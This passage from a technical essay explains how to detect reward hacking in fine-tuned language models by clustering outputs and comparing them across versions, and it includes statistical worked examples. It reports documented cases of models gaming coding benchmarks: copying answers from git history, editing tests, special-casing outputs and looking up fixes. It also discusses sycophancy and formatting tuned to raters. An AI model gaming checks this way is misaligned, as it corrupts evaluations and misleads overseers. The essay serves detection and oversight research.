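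A list of such words is only a hint, so someone still has to read the outputs. In user studies from *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people compared the diversity of two sets of outputs more accurately with a graph that merged the outputs, but identified specific differences between the sets more accurately from a plain list.

### Testing whether a cluster has grown

In the example, the cluster's share rises from 30 in 2,000 (1.5%) to 120 in 2,000 (6%). The two-proportion test compares this difference with the random fluctuation to expect if both versions had the same true share:

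$$z = \frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_{\text{after}}}+\dfrac{1}{n_{\text{before}}}\right)}}$$

The pooled share $p$ is 150 in 4,000, or 3.75%. The denominator is 0.0060 and the difference is 0.045, so $z$ is about 7.5. With 40 clusters to test, the Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off from 1.96 to about 3.2, and the cluster's $z$ is still well above it. A rise from 30 to 60 would have fallen just short, so with this much data a cluster of that size has to slightly more than double for the test to detect the change.

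This test treats all 4,000 outputs as independent, but they come in pairs, one from each version for every prompt. McNemar's test uses the pairing. It ignores prompts for which both answers are in the cluster or neither is, and compares the prompts where only the new answer is there ($b$) with those where only the old one is ($c$):

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If 20 prompts have both answers in the cluster, $b$ is 100 and $c$ is 10, and $z$ is about 8.6. Pairing also shows which clusters the earlier answers to those 100 prompts were in. If most were in a cluster of answers that list a plan's risks, praise has replaced warnings, which is more worrying than praise added to warnings.

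A significant $z$ can still mislead if the developer found the cluster and tested it on the same outputs. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, describe two problems with this. One is overfitting, in which an analyst mistakes a category that fits chance features of the sample for a real effect. The other is that the categories depend on the sample. If some outputs had been different, the algorithm would have drawn different clusters and put other, unchanged outputs in different categories.

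Egami and colleagues address this by discovering the categories on one part of the data and estimating the effect on the rest. The developer could cluster the answers to 1,000 of the prompts, fix the clusters and their labels, and then assign the answers to the other 1,000 prompts to the nearest cluster. Both answers to a prompt should stay in the same half. The expected counts in the second half are 15 and 60, and $z$ falls to about 5.3 because the test uses only half the data, but it is still above the cut-off of 3.2. If the developer chose to test only this cluster, the cut-off would be 1.96.

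Splitting the data matters less if the clustering algorithm doesn't know which version produced each output and the developer runs it only once. If fine-tuning had changed nothing, a cluster would then be no more likely than a random sample to contain mostly one version's outputs. In practice, people try different settings until they see something interesting. Trying 45 settings with 40 clusters each gives 1,800 chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni cut-off for that many tests is a z-score of about 4.2, but the correction has to count abandoned analyses too, and few people keep track of them.

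### How the settings change the result

The choice of $k$ can hide the example's cluster in two ways. With only five clusters, k-means might merge it with a group that contains 400 outputs from each version. The counts would become 430 and 520, and $z$ would drop from 7.5 to about 3.3. That is still significant for five tests, but fewer than a quarter of the cluster's outputs from the new version would contain the praise, so its label would probably describe something else. With 400 clusters, the same outputs might be split among ten small clusters, just as paraphrasing splits them among phrases. If each cluster grew from 3 to 12, each $z$ would be about 2.3, far below the cut-off of 3.8 for 400 tests.

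HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size creates the same difficulty, since a minimum of 200 would rule out a cluster of 150. A less obvious setting, the minimum number of samples, controls how dense a region must be. The documentation for hdbscan, a software package for the algorithm, demonstrates both settings on a collection of handwritten digits. Raising the minimum size from 15 to 30 merged some of the clusters. Raising it to 60 left only two, even though several of the earlier clusters had probably had more than 60 members. The density requirement had also risen, because the package sets it equal to the minimum size by default. Setting the density requirement back to 15 recovered most of the original clusters.

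On real text, the results can depend heavily on the settings. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) ran BERTopic with 45 settings on people's tellings of Cinderella and got anywhere from 2 to 114 topics. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) compared their own tool with HDBSCAN on three sets of agent records. The best minimum cluster size for HDBSCAN was 128 on one set, 256 on another and 2 on the third. They could identify the best size only because they already knew which actions were exploits, which someone searching for an unknown exploit would not know. A sensible precaution is to choose several settings in advance and check whether the same outputs appear in a growing cluster under most of them.

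### What a comparison across fine-tuning has found

Very little published work applies topic models to a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. The closest study, *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), examined whether models' opinions become narrower and did not look for exploits. For eight families of open models, it compared the base version, trained only to predict text, with the version the developer released after all further training. Each model answered each of 64 rewordings of a question about the best way to deal with climate change 50 times.

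Base models often go off topic, which would make their outputs look more varied than they are. The researchers therefore used an LLM to extract keywords for the solutions in each answer and analysed those instead of the full answers. They clustered the embeddings of 12,000 keywords with HDBSCAN, corrected and named the clusters by hand, and assigned the remaining 83,568 keywords to the nearest clusters. This produced 48 topics, and a manual check found 89% of the assignments correct. They then used a statistical model to estimate how further training changed each topic's frequency, allowing for differences between model families and question wordings.

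Renewable energy became much more common, while alternative economic systems, socio-political approaches and nuclear energy became rarer. The paper reports an odds ratio of 44.7 for renewable energy in the larger trained models compared with the smaller base models, but describes it as "times more likely". An odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of frequencies. For example, if the base models had mentioned renewable energy in 20% of answers (odds of 0.25), an odds ratio of 44.7 would mean the trained models mentioned it in about 92% (odds of about 11.2), which is 4.6 times as often. The comparison also mixes the effect of training with that of model size.

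The method can find large changes that nobody specified beforehand. A repeat on homelessness and poverty found a similar pattern, with universal basic income becoming more common in the answers and pension reform less common. But the study did not measure rewards, and each comparison covers everything a developer did after the base model, so it cannot attribute a change to any one reward. It is also not obvious that more mentions of renewable energy are unwanted. The keywords recorded only which solutions an answer mentioned, so the 48 topics would have looked the same if the trained models had begun flattering everyone who asked.

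### Subject and manner

Ordinary embeddings have a milder form of the same limitation, which is the main technical problem with this approach. *StyleDistance* (2024) explains that developers usually train embedding models to place texts with similar meanings close together. Clusters therefore tend to group answers by subject, while an exploit is often a way of answering that appears across many subjects. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025) embedded five models' outputs on ten tasks and found that the outputs formed distinct clusters by task.

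Suppose the 2,000 prompts in the example cover 40 subjects, with 50 prompts on each, and the flattery is spread evenly across them. If the 40 clusters match the subjects, every cluster has 50 outputs from each version. The average number of flattering answers per cluster rises from less than one to three, but no cluster grows, so every $z$ is exactly zero.

This problem is less serious for template replies that take up most of an answer. If an answer's wording hardly depends on the prompt, its embedding can't depend much on the prompt either. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* also found a central cluster of generic, template-like replies that recurred across tasks and models.

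Using identical prompts for both versions is still necessary, but it does nothing to bring the flattering answers together, as the example shows.

Subtracting paired embeddings goes further. For each prompt, the developer subtracts the earlier answer's embedding from the later one's and clusters the differences. Imagine that an embedding had only two numbers, one for subject and one for flattery:

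| Prompt | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | (9, 1) | (9, 4) | (0, 3) |
| Sourdough | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (0, 3) |

Clustering the answers would group them by subject, because the two flattering answers are 7 apart while the old and new answers about tax are only 3 apart. The difference between the old and new answers is the same for tax and sourdough, so clustering the differences would put the two subjects together.

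Real embeddings don't separate so neatly. Praising a tax plan and praising a loaf may move the embedding in somewhat different directions. Two answers to the same prompt also differ even when the same version produces both, and subtraction keeps all of that noise. A useful control is to sample the earlier version twice, subtract one set from the other, and see what clusters appear when the model hasn't changed. Subtraction is largely untested on real exploits. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) did pair embeddings by prompt, for 32 models and 10,000 prompts, but one of its main measures averages the distance between the paired answers, which shows how far apart two models are but not how they differ.

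Another possibility is an embedding trained to represent style and ignore content. *StyleDistance* trains one on synthetic examples generated by a language model and reports better separation than earlier methods. However, *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) calls separating style from content "a longstanding and possibly insurmountable problem". Some exploits, such as agreeing with a false claim, change the content of an answer as well as its tone.

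The remaining remedy is to summarise each output before embedding it, leaving its subject out of the summary. Anthropic built Clio, an early large-scale system of this kind, to study how people use its assistant Claude (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Clio embeds the answers, clusters them with k-means, has a model write a title and summary for each cluster, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known categories, it recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

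Clio was good at finding patterns that are invisible in single conversations, and it led Anthropic to a network of accounts generating spam. Its clusters mostly describe what users ask for, so to find exploits it would need to cluster conversations by the model's replies instead. Clio also discards clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts, to protect privacy, so it could miss a new exploit while it is still rare.

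Hodoscope compares how densely different groups' actions cluster. An LLM summarises each action in about ten words on what the agent did and ten on why, leaving out file names, libraries and other project details. Searches for a function in two different programs should therefore get nearly the same summary. Zhong and colleagues tested the tool without this step. On one set of coding-agent records, a reviewer following its ranking would have reached the first confirmed exploit after 31 actions on average without summaries, and after 3 with them. The delay was much smaller on the other two sets. The groups compared were different models or different tasks, not versions of one model.

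This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but a summary can discard the exploit. For example, "Explained the boiling point of water, for a user who asked" leaves out the answer's heading, five bullets and bold type. Asking the summariser to mention layout and flattery would preserve them, but the developer would again have to list exploits in advance. A general instruction, such as "describe how the answer responds, not what it is about", seems a reasonable compromise for conversations. I expect it to work better for flattery than for subtle changes in reasoning, which a short summary can easily miss.

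### Describing the differences in words

A language model can describe how two sets of texts differ, without anyone having to label clusters afterwards. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) does this in two steps. First, a proposer based on GPT-3 read repeated samples of five texts from each set and suggested 60 descriptions in total, such as "is more positive". A verifier then checked each description on 400 random pairs, one text from each set, and ranked the descriptions by how often they identified which set a text came from. On 54 classification tasks, the best system produced a description close to the human one 76% of the time, compared with 7% for a smaller model without special training or a verifier.

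Those tasks compared sets that differed throughout, such as spam and ordinary messages. An exploit in 6% of outputs is much harder to detect. Five random outputs from the later version would include a flattering one only 27% of the time. Choosing the text that better fits even a perfect description of the flattery would be right for about 52% of random pairs, counting ties as half, because most pairs contain no flattery. The 2022 system reduces the first problem by choosing texts that a classifier scores as most typical of each set. Clustering the outputs first helps with both problems, because the proposer can then compare the growing cluster with everything outside it.

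*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) clusters prompts instead of outputs, using the tendency of embeddings to group texts by subject. Both versions of the model answer the prompts in each cluster, so the subject is roughly constant and the remaining differences come from the models. An LLM reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of one difference. Another LLM, which doesn't know which version produced an answer, scores answers to held-out prompts by how well they fit the description. The method keeps a description only if the scores separate the versions, with the false discovery rate held at 5%.

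One experiment compared a model with a copy instructed to adopt one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, though only about 65% of the prompt clusters on other subjects revealed it. Another experiment compared a Llama model with a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. On one set of prompts, an average of 108 of the 135 proposed differences passed the test. Many of these probably describe the same few changes, since each cluster produces its own description. The method could still miss a rare exploit that appears in only about one answer in 20, because a cluster's single description may cover a more common difference instead.

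*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to list the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, then embeds and clusters those descriptions instead of the answers. "Praises the user's tax plan" and "praises the user's loaf" then have a good chance of ending up in the same cluster. An LLM summarises each cluster as a hypothesis, and a judge tests it on 500 new prompts.

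One of their comparisons tested a Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The method reported that the fine-tuned version gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. The judge found this difference in only 3.4% of the test pairs, about 17 of 500, but each time it identified the fine-tuned version as the one giving such advice. The method also reported that answers had become much shorter, and the researchers confirmed this by counting tokens. The average fell from 495.8 to 68.1. The method can therefore find both rare and general changes, at least when the fine-tuning is this strong.

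The method failed on a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. The hypotheses described real side effects, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but not the assumption. The researchers found that the model had never stated the assumption in response to their prompts, few of which called for it. Better clustering would not have helped, because the outputs contained too little evidence of the assumption. A developer who suspects a similar problem needs different prompts or a method that examines the model's internal activity.

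## How well has clustering found real exploits?

Clustering has exposed at least one previously unreported exploit, in which AI agents copied the answers to a coding benchmark from a project's own version history. Hodoscope, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, found this exploit and recovered known ones in two other tests. These tests are the best evidence that the approach works, but none compared a model before and after fine-tuning.

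### How Hodoscope works

Hodoscope analyses agents, which work through a task in a long series of actions such as opening a file or running the tests. One exploit can easily get lost in a long run, so the tool treats each action separately. Zhong and colleagues describe a procedure with six steps:

1. Split every run into actions, each a single use of a tool together with its result.
2. Have an LLM summarise what the agent did and why.
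3. Embed each summary as a list of 3,072 numbers.
4. Project the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map.
5. Estimate how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map.
6. Subtract the other groups' average density, and direct a person to the places where one group stands out.

The instruction for step 2 requires failed actions to be summarized as failures, so "moved a file" and "failed to move a file" get different summaries. The researchers refined this instruction on 19 hand-picked examples of ordinary actions, none of which involved cheating.

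For step 4, Hodoscope uses t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together on the map. A large group could dominate the layout, so the tool duplicates actions from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. It discards the copies before step 5.

The density estimate places a small bell-shaped bump on every action, adds up the bumps and divides by the number of actions. Every group's density therefore has the same total, however many actions the group contains. With $K$ groups, the density difference of group $g$ at point $p$ is

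$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where $\hat f_g$ is the estimated density of group $g$. Suppose the group under review has a density of 0.08 at some point, and two other groups have 0.01 and 0.03. The others average 0.02, so the density difference is 0.06. The map colours such regions red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the original action.

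Hodoscope can also put the actions in a fixed order for review. It starts with the action that has the largest density difference, then repeatedly picks the action $i$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(i) = w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

Here $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, $S$ is the set of actions already picked, and $w$ converts the density difference into a weight, which is 1 for the largest difference and 0.1 for a difference of zero. The second factor is the distance to the nearest action already picked, which prevents the list from filling with near-copies.

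In the same example, suppose 0.06 is the largest difference on the map, so the reviewer sees the action with that difference first. A near-copy of it has a weight of about 1 but is only 0.05 away, so it scores 0.05. Another action, with a difference of 0.02, has a weight of 0.4 and is 2 away, so it scores 0.8. An ordinary action with no difference is 3 away and scores 0.3. The action that scores 0.8 would come next.

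The map is a weak point because t-SNE can show perfectly clear clusters in data that barely have any, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. This happens because adding a constant to all the squared distances between points leaves the map unchanged. For example, if the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 9 between them, points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109, so the distances differ by only about 4%, but t-SNE can draw the same map.

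This is less damaging to Hodoscope than it sounds, because the tool compares groups at the same point on one map, and a cluster that is purely an artefact should contain actions from every group. Two other distortions matter more. Bergam and colleagues found that extreme outliers often end up inside an ordinary cluster, where a reviewer could overlook a rare exploit. *DR-SNE* (2026) points out that t-SNE can also distort density, which could change the order in which a reviewer sees two real differences.

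### What it found

The three tests covered 63,703 actions in total. In each, the researchers compared one group with a reference.

| Test | Group under review | Reference | Actions under review | Share matching an exploit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14 other models | 940 | 17.3% |
| ImpossibleBench | GPT-5 on impossible tasks | GPT-5 on the original tasks | 26,375 | 1.1% |
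| SWE-bench | iQuest-Coder-V1 | 4 other models | 4,006 | 3.3% |

The new discovery came from Commit0, a benchmark that strips most of the code from a real software project and asks an agent to rewrite it. The original setup left the project's history in place, so an agent could use git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, to open an earlier version and copy the missing parts. On the map, a cluster of git commands stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The researchers read some of these actions and found that the model was copying code this way.

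The team that runs the benchmark then removed the history and tested the models again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, reports the results for five models:

| Model | Score before fix | Score after fix | Runtime before (s) | Runtime after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 | 1,404 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 | 2,947 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 | 1,079 |
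| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 | 1,033 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 | 2,921 |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three, and each of the other four models lost two. Any one model could lose two tasks by chance, so the scores alone are weak evidence that those four cheated. The evidence that MiniMax-M2.5 cheated is much stronger, because its runtime nearly quadrupled and the researchers had read the actions in which it copied code.

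The second test used a benchmark designed to make cheating obvious. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions imply that a function should return 4, the test might require 5. The agent is told to prioritize the instructions, so any pass counts as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of these tasks.

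Hodoscope's map had separate clusters corresponding to three of the four exploit types that *ImpossibleBench* had already described: editing the tests, adding code for special cases, and storing hidden information that changes a program's answers. The fourth type is redefining the equality comparison so that any answer counts as correct. Hodoscope's developers don't list a cluster for it, although GPT-5 used each of the four types in over 14% of its cheating on one version of the tasks. Two of the three developers had also created *ImpossibleBench*, so they knew what its exploits looked like.

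The third test used SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs. The developers of iQuest-Coder-V1 had first evaluated the model with outdated software images that exposed later versions of the code, including the fixes. Hodoscope's map showed a distinct cluster of "git log" commands, which list a project's past changes. The cluster held 79 of the model's 4,006 actions, or 2.0%. (The 3.3% in the table also includes "git show", which displays a particular change.) Zhong and colleagues describe this as a blind rediscovery of a known problem. According to a technical review, *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the model's score fell from 81.4% to 76.2% in a corrected evaluation, so the cluster was visible even though the flaw changed the score only modestly.

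Each of the three investigations took the researchers less than ten minutes of reviewing and at most 12 actions. They were experts using their own tool, so other reviewers may well be slower.

### How much reading it saves

To measure how much reading a reviewer is saved, Zhong and colleagues wrote rules that identify clear exploits, such as edits to test files or certain git commands. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read, in a given order, up to and including the first match. The figures are averages over ten random halves of the data.

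| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN with the best settings | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reached the first match 6 to 23 times sooner than random sampling. On Commit0, this meant reviewing only five fewer actions. More than one in six of MiniMax-M2.5's actions there matched the rule, so almost any method would have found one quickly. The saving on ImpossibleBench is more impressive because only about one action in 90 matched.

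Comparing the two groups is the tool's central idea, but it made a large difference in only one of the three tests. Without the comparison, the tool favours regions where the reviewed group's own actions are dense. This worked about as well on Commit0 and SWE-bench, probably because an agent's git commands have nearly identical summaries and so form a tight cluster whatever the other models do. On ImpossibleBench, removing the comparison raised the average from 4 to 62, but with a standard deviation of 72 across the ten repetitions. The quantitative evidence for using a reference therefore comes mainly from one test, where the two groups worked on different versions of the tasks.

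Ignoring density was worse than random. The order then depends only on distance, so the reviewer first sees the extremes of the map, which are mostly oddities. Using the weaker models barely hurt the results, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the quality of the models it uses.

HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three tests, even with its minimum cluster size tuned using the correct answers. The researchers fitted it to the reference groups, then ranked highest the reviewed actions that belonged least clearly to any cluster. This finds actions that are unusual for the other groups, but a single mistyped command can rank as high as a command the model uses 79 times. Hodoscope's density difference is largest where the reviewed group is dense and the others are sparse, the pattern a repeated exploit should produce.

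The experiment did not test the simpler method of clustering both sets of outputs together and comparing their shares of each cluster, so this result is not evidence against that method. The choice of algorithm may matter less when the representation already separates exploits from honest work. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) clustered compact records, taken during training, of how each answer would change the model's weights. The gaps in performance between k-means, HDBSCAN and several other algorithms were modest.

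On ImpossibleBench, the matching rule covers only edits to test files, so it misses exploits that use special cases or hidden state. Zhong and colleagues note that a reviewer might therefore find a real exploit even sooner than the figures suggest. But so might a reviewer reading in random order. If exploits really made up 3% of the actions, that reviewer would find one after about 33 actions, not 91. Since both numbers could fall, the 23-fold saving could be too high or too low.

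A reviewer may also see an exploit without recognising it. A single "git log" looks like normal work, and an LLM judge shown one of these commands called it routine. The first 20 actions in Hodoscope's order contained an average of only 1.2 matches on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench, so a reviewer who did not already know about the exploit could easily miss the only example. The map is probably better than the list here, because it shows that the command belongs to a cluster that the other models lack.

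### How many outputs a rare exploit needs

The exploits in these tests were fairly common, and a developer may need to find much rarer ones. Published rates vary widely. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cites a NIST estimate of cheating in 0.3% of logs from one cybersecurity benchmark, but found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts in his own audit. The two figures have different denominators, which explains part of the gap. The best model in Gray Swan's December 2026 tests had a rate of 0.8%.

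If a behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of outputs, the probability that $n$ independent outputs contain no example is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of at least one example, this has to be 5% or less, which gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A reviewer needs to read about 375 randomly chosen outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 0.8% of them, and about 3,000 if it occurs in 0.1%. Drug regulators use the same rule in reverse. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of $n$ patients has a given side effect, its true rate could still be as high as $3/n$. Likewise, a developer who finds no exploit in 3,000 outputs can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, and only if the reviewer would have recognised an exploit.

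If a visible cluster needs 20 examples and an exploit appears in 0.1% of outputs, a developer should expect to need 20,000 outputs. A sample of that size would often fall slightly short of 20 examples by chance, so the developer would need about 28,000 outputs for a 95% chance of reaching 20.

An exploit is also harder to detect if the earlier version already produced it. With 20,000 outputs from each version, a rise from 0 to 20 examples has a $z$ of about 4.5, which passes the cut-off of 3.2 for 40 clusters, but a rise from 10 to 20 has a $z$ of only about 1.8. The developer would need roughly 61,000 outputs from each version before a doubling from 0.05% to 0.1% could be expected to reach the cut-off.

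Summarising that many outputs is affordable. Hodoscope processed 11,855 long agent actions for about $35, so 56,000 similar actions would cost around $165. Running agents on thousands of tasks is likely to cost far more.

These calculations assume that the outputs are independent, which often isn't true. Suppose an exploit appears only in 10% of answers to 1% of prompts. Its overall rate is 0.1%, but if the developer collects 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 prompts can trigger it. One answer to each of 3,000 prompts would be much better. Actions from the same run are not independent either. A cluster of 79 actions could come from 79 runs or from five, and five runs would be much weaker evidence of a habit, so counting the runs helps too.

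*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to extrapolate from smaller samples. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a particular behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities in the sample to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts. The forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times larger than the sample. However, the method needs a target behaviour, so it can estimate the risk from a suspected exploit but cannot discover an unknown one.

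### Choosing the reference outputs

More data will not reveal an exploit that is equally common in the reference outputs, because the density difference is then zero. The reference outputs should therefore lack the exploit but otherwise resemble the outputs under review. It is hard to check that they lack an exploit nobody has identified.

For fine-tuning, the natural comparison is with the model from just before the run, answering the same prompts. Pope and colleagues made this comparison and confirmed more differences when the model had changed more. Using the same set of prompts, they confirmed an average of 108 differences after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 41 after an edit to a model's factual knowledge. But they were looking for side effects in general and had no known exploit to find.

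The version just before the run may already have the exploit, as OpenAI's models did with goblins. Comparing each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) only with the previous one can also miss slow growth. Suppose an exploit rises from 1% to 6% of outputs over ten checkpoints, in steps of half a percentage point. With 2,000 outputs from each checkpoint, comparing the first two gives a $z$ of about 1.4, and later steps give lower values. Comparing the first checkpoint with the last gives about 8.6. A developer should therefore keep one early checkpoint as a fixed reference.

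The base model is the earliest reference and the least likely to have learned an exploit from later rewards. But its outputs differ from the fine-tuned model's in so many ways that an exploit would be one of many growing clusters, and the developer couldn't tell which stage of training had produced it.

Outsiders often have only other companies' models to compare with, and these may share the exploit. Hodoscope's release post, *hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, mentions that Claude Opus had also copied code from the history in Commit0, so the comparison group included a model that used the exploit. The cluster still stood out because the density difference formula averages over the other groups. If one of the 14 other models used the exploit as often as MiniMax-M2.5, the difference would shrink by only a fourteenth, and if seven did, it would halve.

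When a model is compared with only one reference model, the choice of reference can determine whether clustering finds an exploit. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how far models' scores on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, fell after he removed the version history and restricted internet access. The score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point, that of Opus 4.8 by 14.1 points, and that of Composer 2.5, a model from Jain's own company, Cursor, by 20.7 points. Clustering would probably detect that Opus 4.8 looks up answers if the reference were Opus 4.6, but with Composer 2.5 as the reference it might miss the behaviour, or even show it as something Opus 4.8 does unusually rarely.

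*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) tested 17 models on 38 research tasks and found that the task explained much more of the variation in cheating than the model did. The models cheated in 30.5% of attempts at one broad type of task and 2.9% of attempts at the other. On one task, every model that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Comparing those models with each other could not reveal the exploit, but comparing tasks might.

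Different tasks also call for different honest behaviour, so this kind of comparison will produce many innocent clusters. A closer comparison, based on Jain's restricted environment, could have the same model attempt the same tasks with possible shortcuts blocked. The developer wouldn't need to know the exact exploit, since removing internet access blocks many at once, but would need some idea of where shortcuts might be. Removing access would also block legitimate uses of the internet.

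Clustering without a reference is possible but gives the reviewer much less guidance. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* had an LLM list notable features of 100,000 chat transcripts, then clustered the descriptions. Some clusters described interesting behaviour by Google's Gemini, such as getting stuck in loops or considering whether a scenario was real or a roleplay. The researchers chose which clusters to look at by asking an LLM to rate how interesting each would be to a safety researcher. They did not report finding an exploit.

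The best main reference for checking a fine-tuning run is the model from just before the run. An early checkpoint and a few other models can serve as additional references. A copy of the model fine-tuned on harmless data can help identify changes that any fine-tuning would cause. Each extra comparison adds false alarms, but it may also reveal an exploit that another reference hides.

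## Why are formatting tricks easier to find than sycophancy?

Formatting tricks change the answers, so a program can find them by measuring length or counting headings, without reading the prompts. Sycophancy depends on how the model's answer relates to what the user wrote. After fine-tuning, a model can agree with its users far more often and still give the same mix of answers, in which case the clusters won't change.

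### Counting length and layout

A few lines of code can count the words, bold passages, headings, list items and emojis in every answer, without embeddings. With only five features to test, the Bonferroni cut-off for $z$ is about 2.6, compared with 5.0 for 100,000 phrases.

The tests are also sensitive, because a formatting habit usually affects most answers instead of a small cluster. Suppose a developer collects 2,000 answers from each version, and the average length rises from 200 words to 215, with a standard deviation of 100. The standard error of the difference is $100\sqrt{2/2000}$, or about 3.2 words, so $z$ is about 4.7, even though a person reading a sample would hardly notice 15 extra words. The developer should compare the whole distribution as well as the average, because a model that pads its easy answers and shortens its difficult ones could keep the same average.

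### What voters and reward models favour

The largest body of evidence on what people favour comes from Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much of a model's rank came from style. They modelled the probability that model $a$ beats model $b$ as

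$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(\beta_a - \beta_b + \gamma \cdot z)$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, $\beta$ is a model's strength, $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ is the effect of each difference on the vote. For length, $z$ is the difference divided by the sum of the two lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

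Length had by far the largest effect. When the regression controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added emojis and tone to the regression in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. The coefficients were 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists, 0.014 for bold text and −0.004 for emojis. It would be easy to notice if a fine-tuned model started using more emojis, but these votes give no reason to think that the emojis raised its reward.

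Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case of a model tuned for such votes. In April 2025, an "experimental chat version" reached second place on LMArena, but The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that it dropped to fifth with style control. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Style control lowered the experimental version by only three places, so length and layout probably explain only part of its advantage. LMArena also published over 2,000 of the votes with both models' answers to each prompt, so anyone could use the other model's answers as reference outputs.

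Developers usually train against a reward model instead of live votes, and the direction of a reward model's bias is less predictable. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a leading benchmark. For each school mathematics problem, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier correct answer (about 480 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether that correct answer is the shorter or the wordier one.

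All five reward models had a significant length bias. The oldest gave wordy answers higher scores. Developers of several newer models had chosen training data to remove this effect, but those models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. A developer should therefore look for answers getting shorter as well as longer, since either change can be an exploit.

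Fein and colleagues also found that reward models penalise expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with words such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on such rewards could learn to stop hedging, and a phrase count would show a group of hedging phrases becoming rarer.

### When more formatting is an improvement

A rise in formatting is easy to detect, but it can be hard to tell whether it makes the outputs better. Numbered steps help someone assembling a desk, and a worked explanation needs more words than a bare answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with real quality in ways their regression can't separate.

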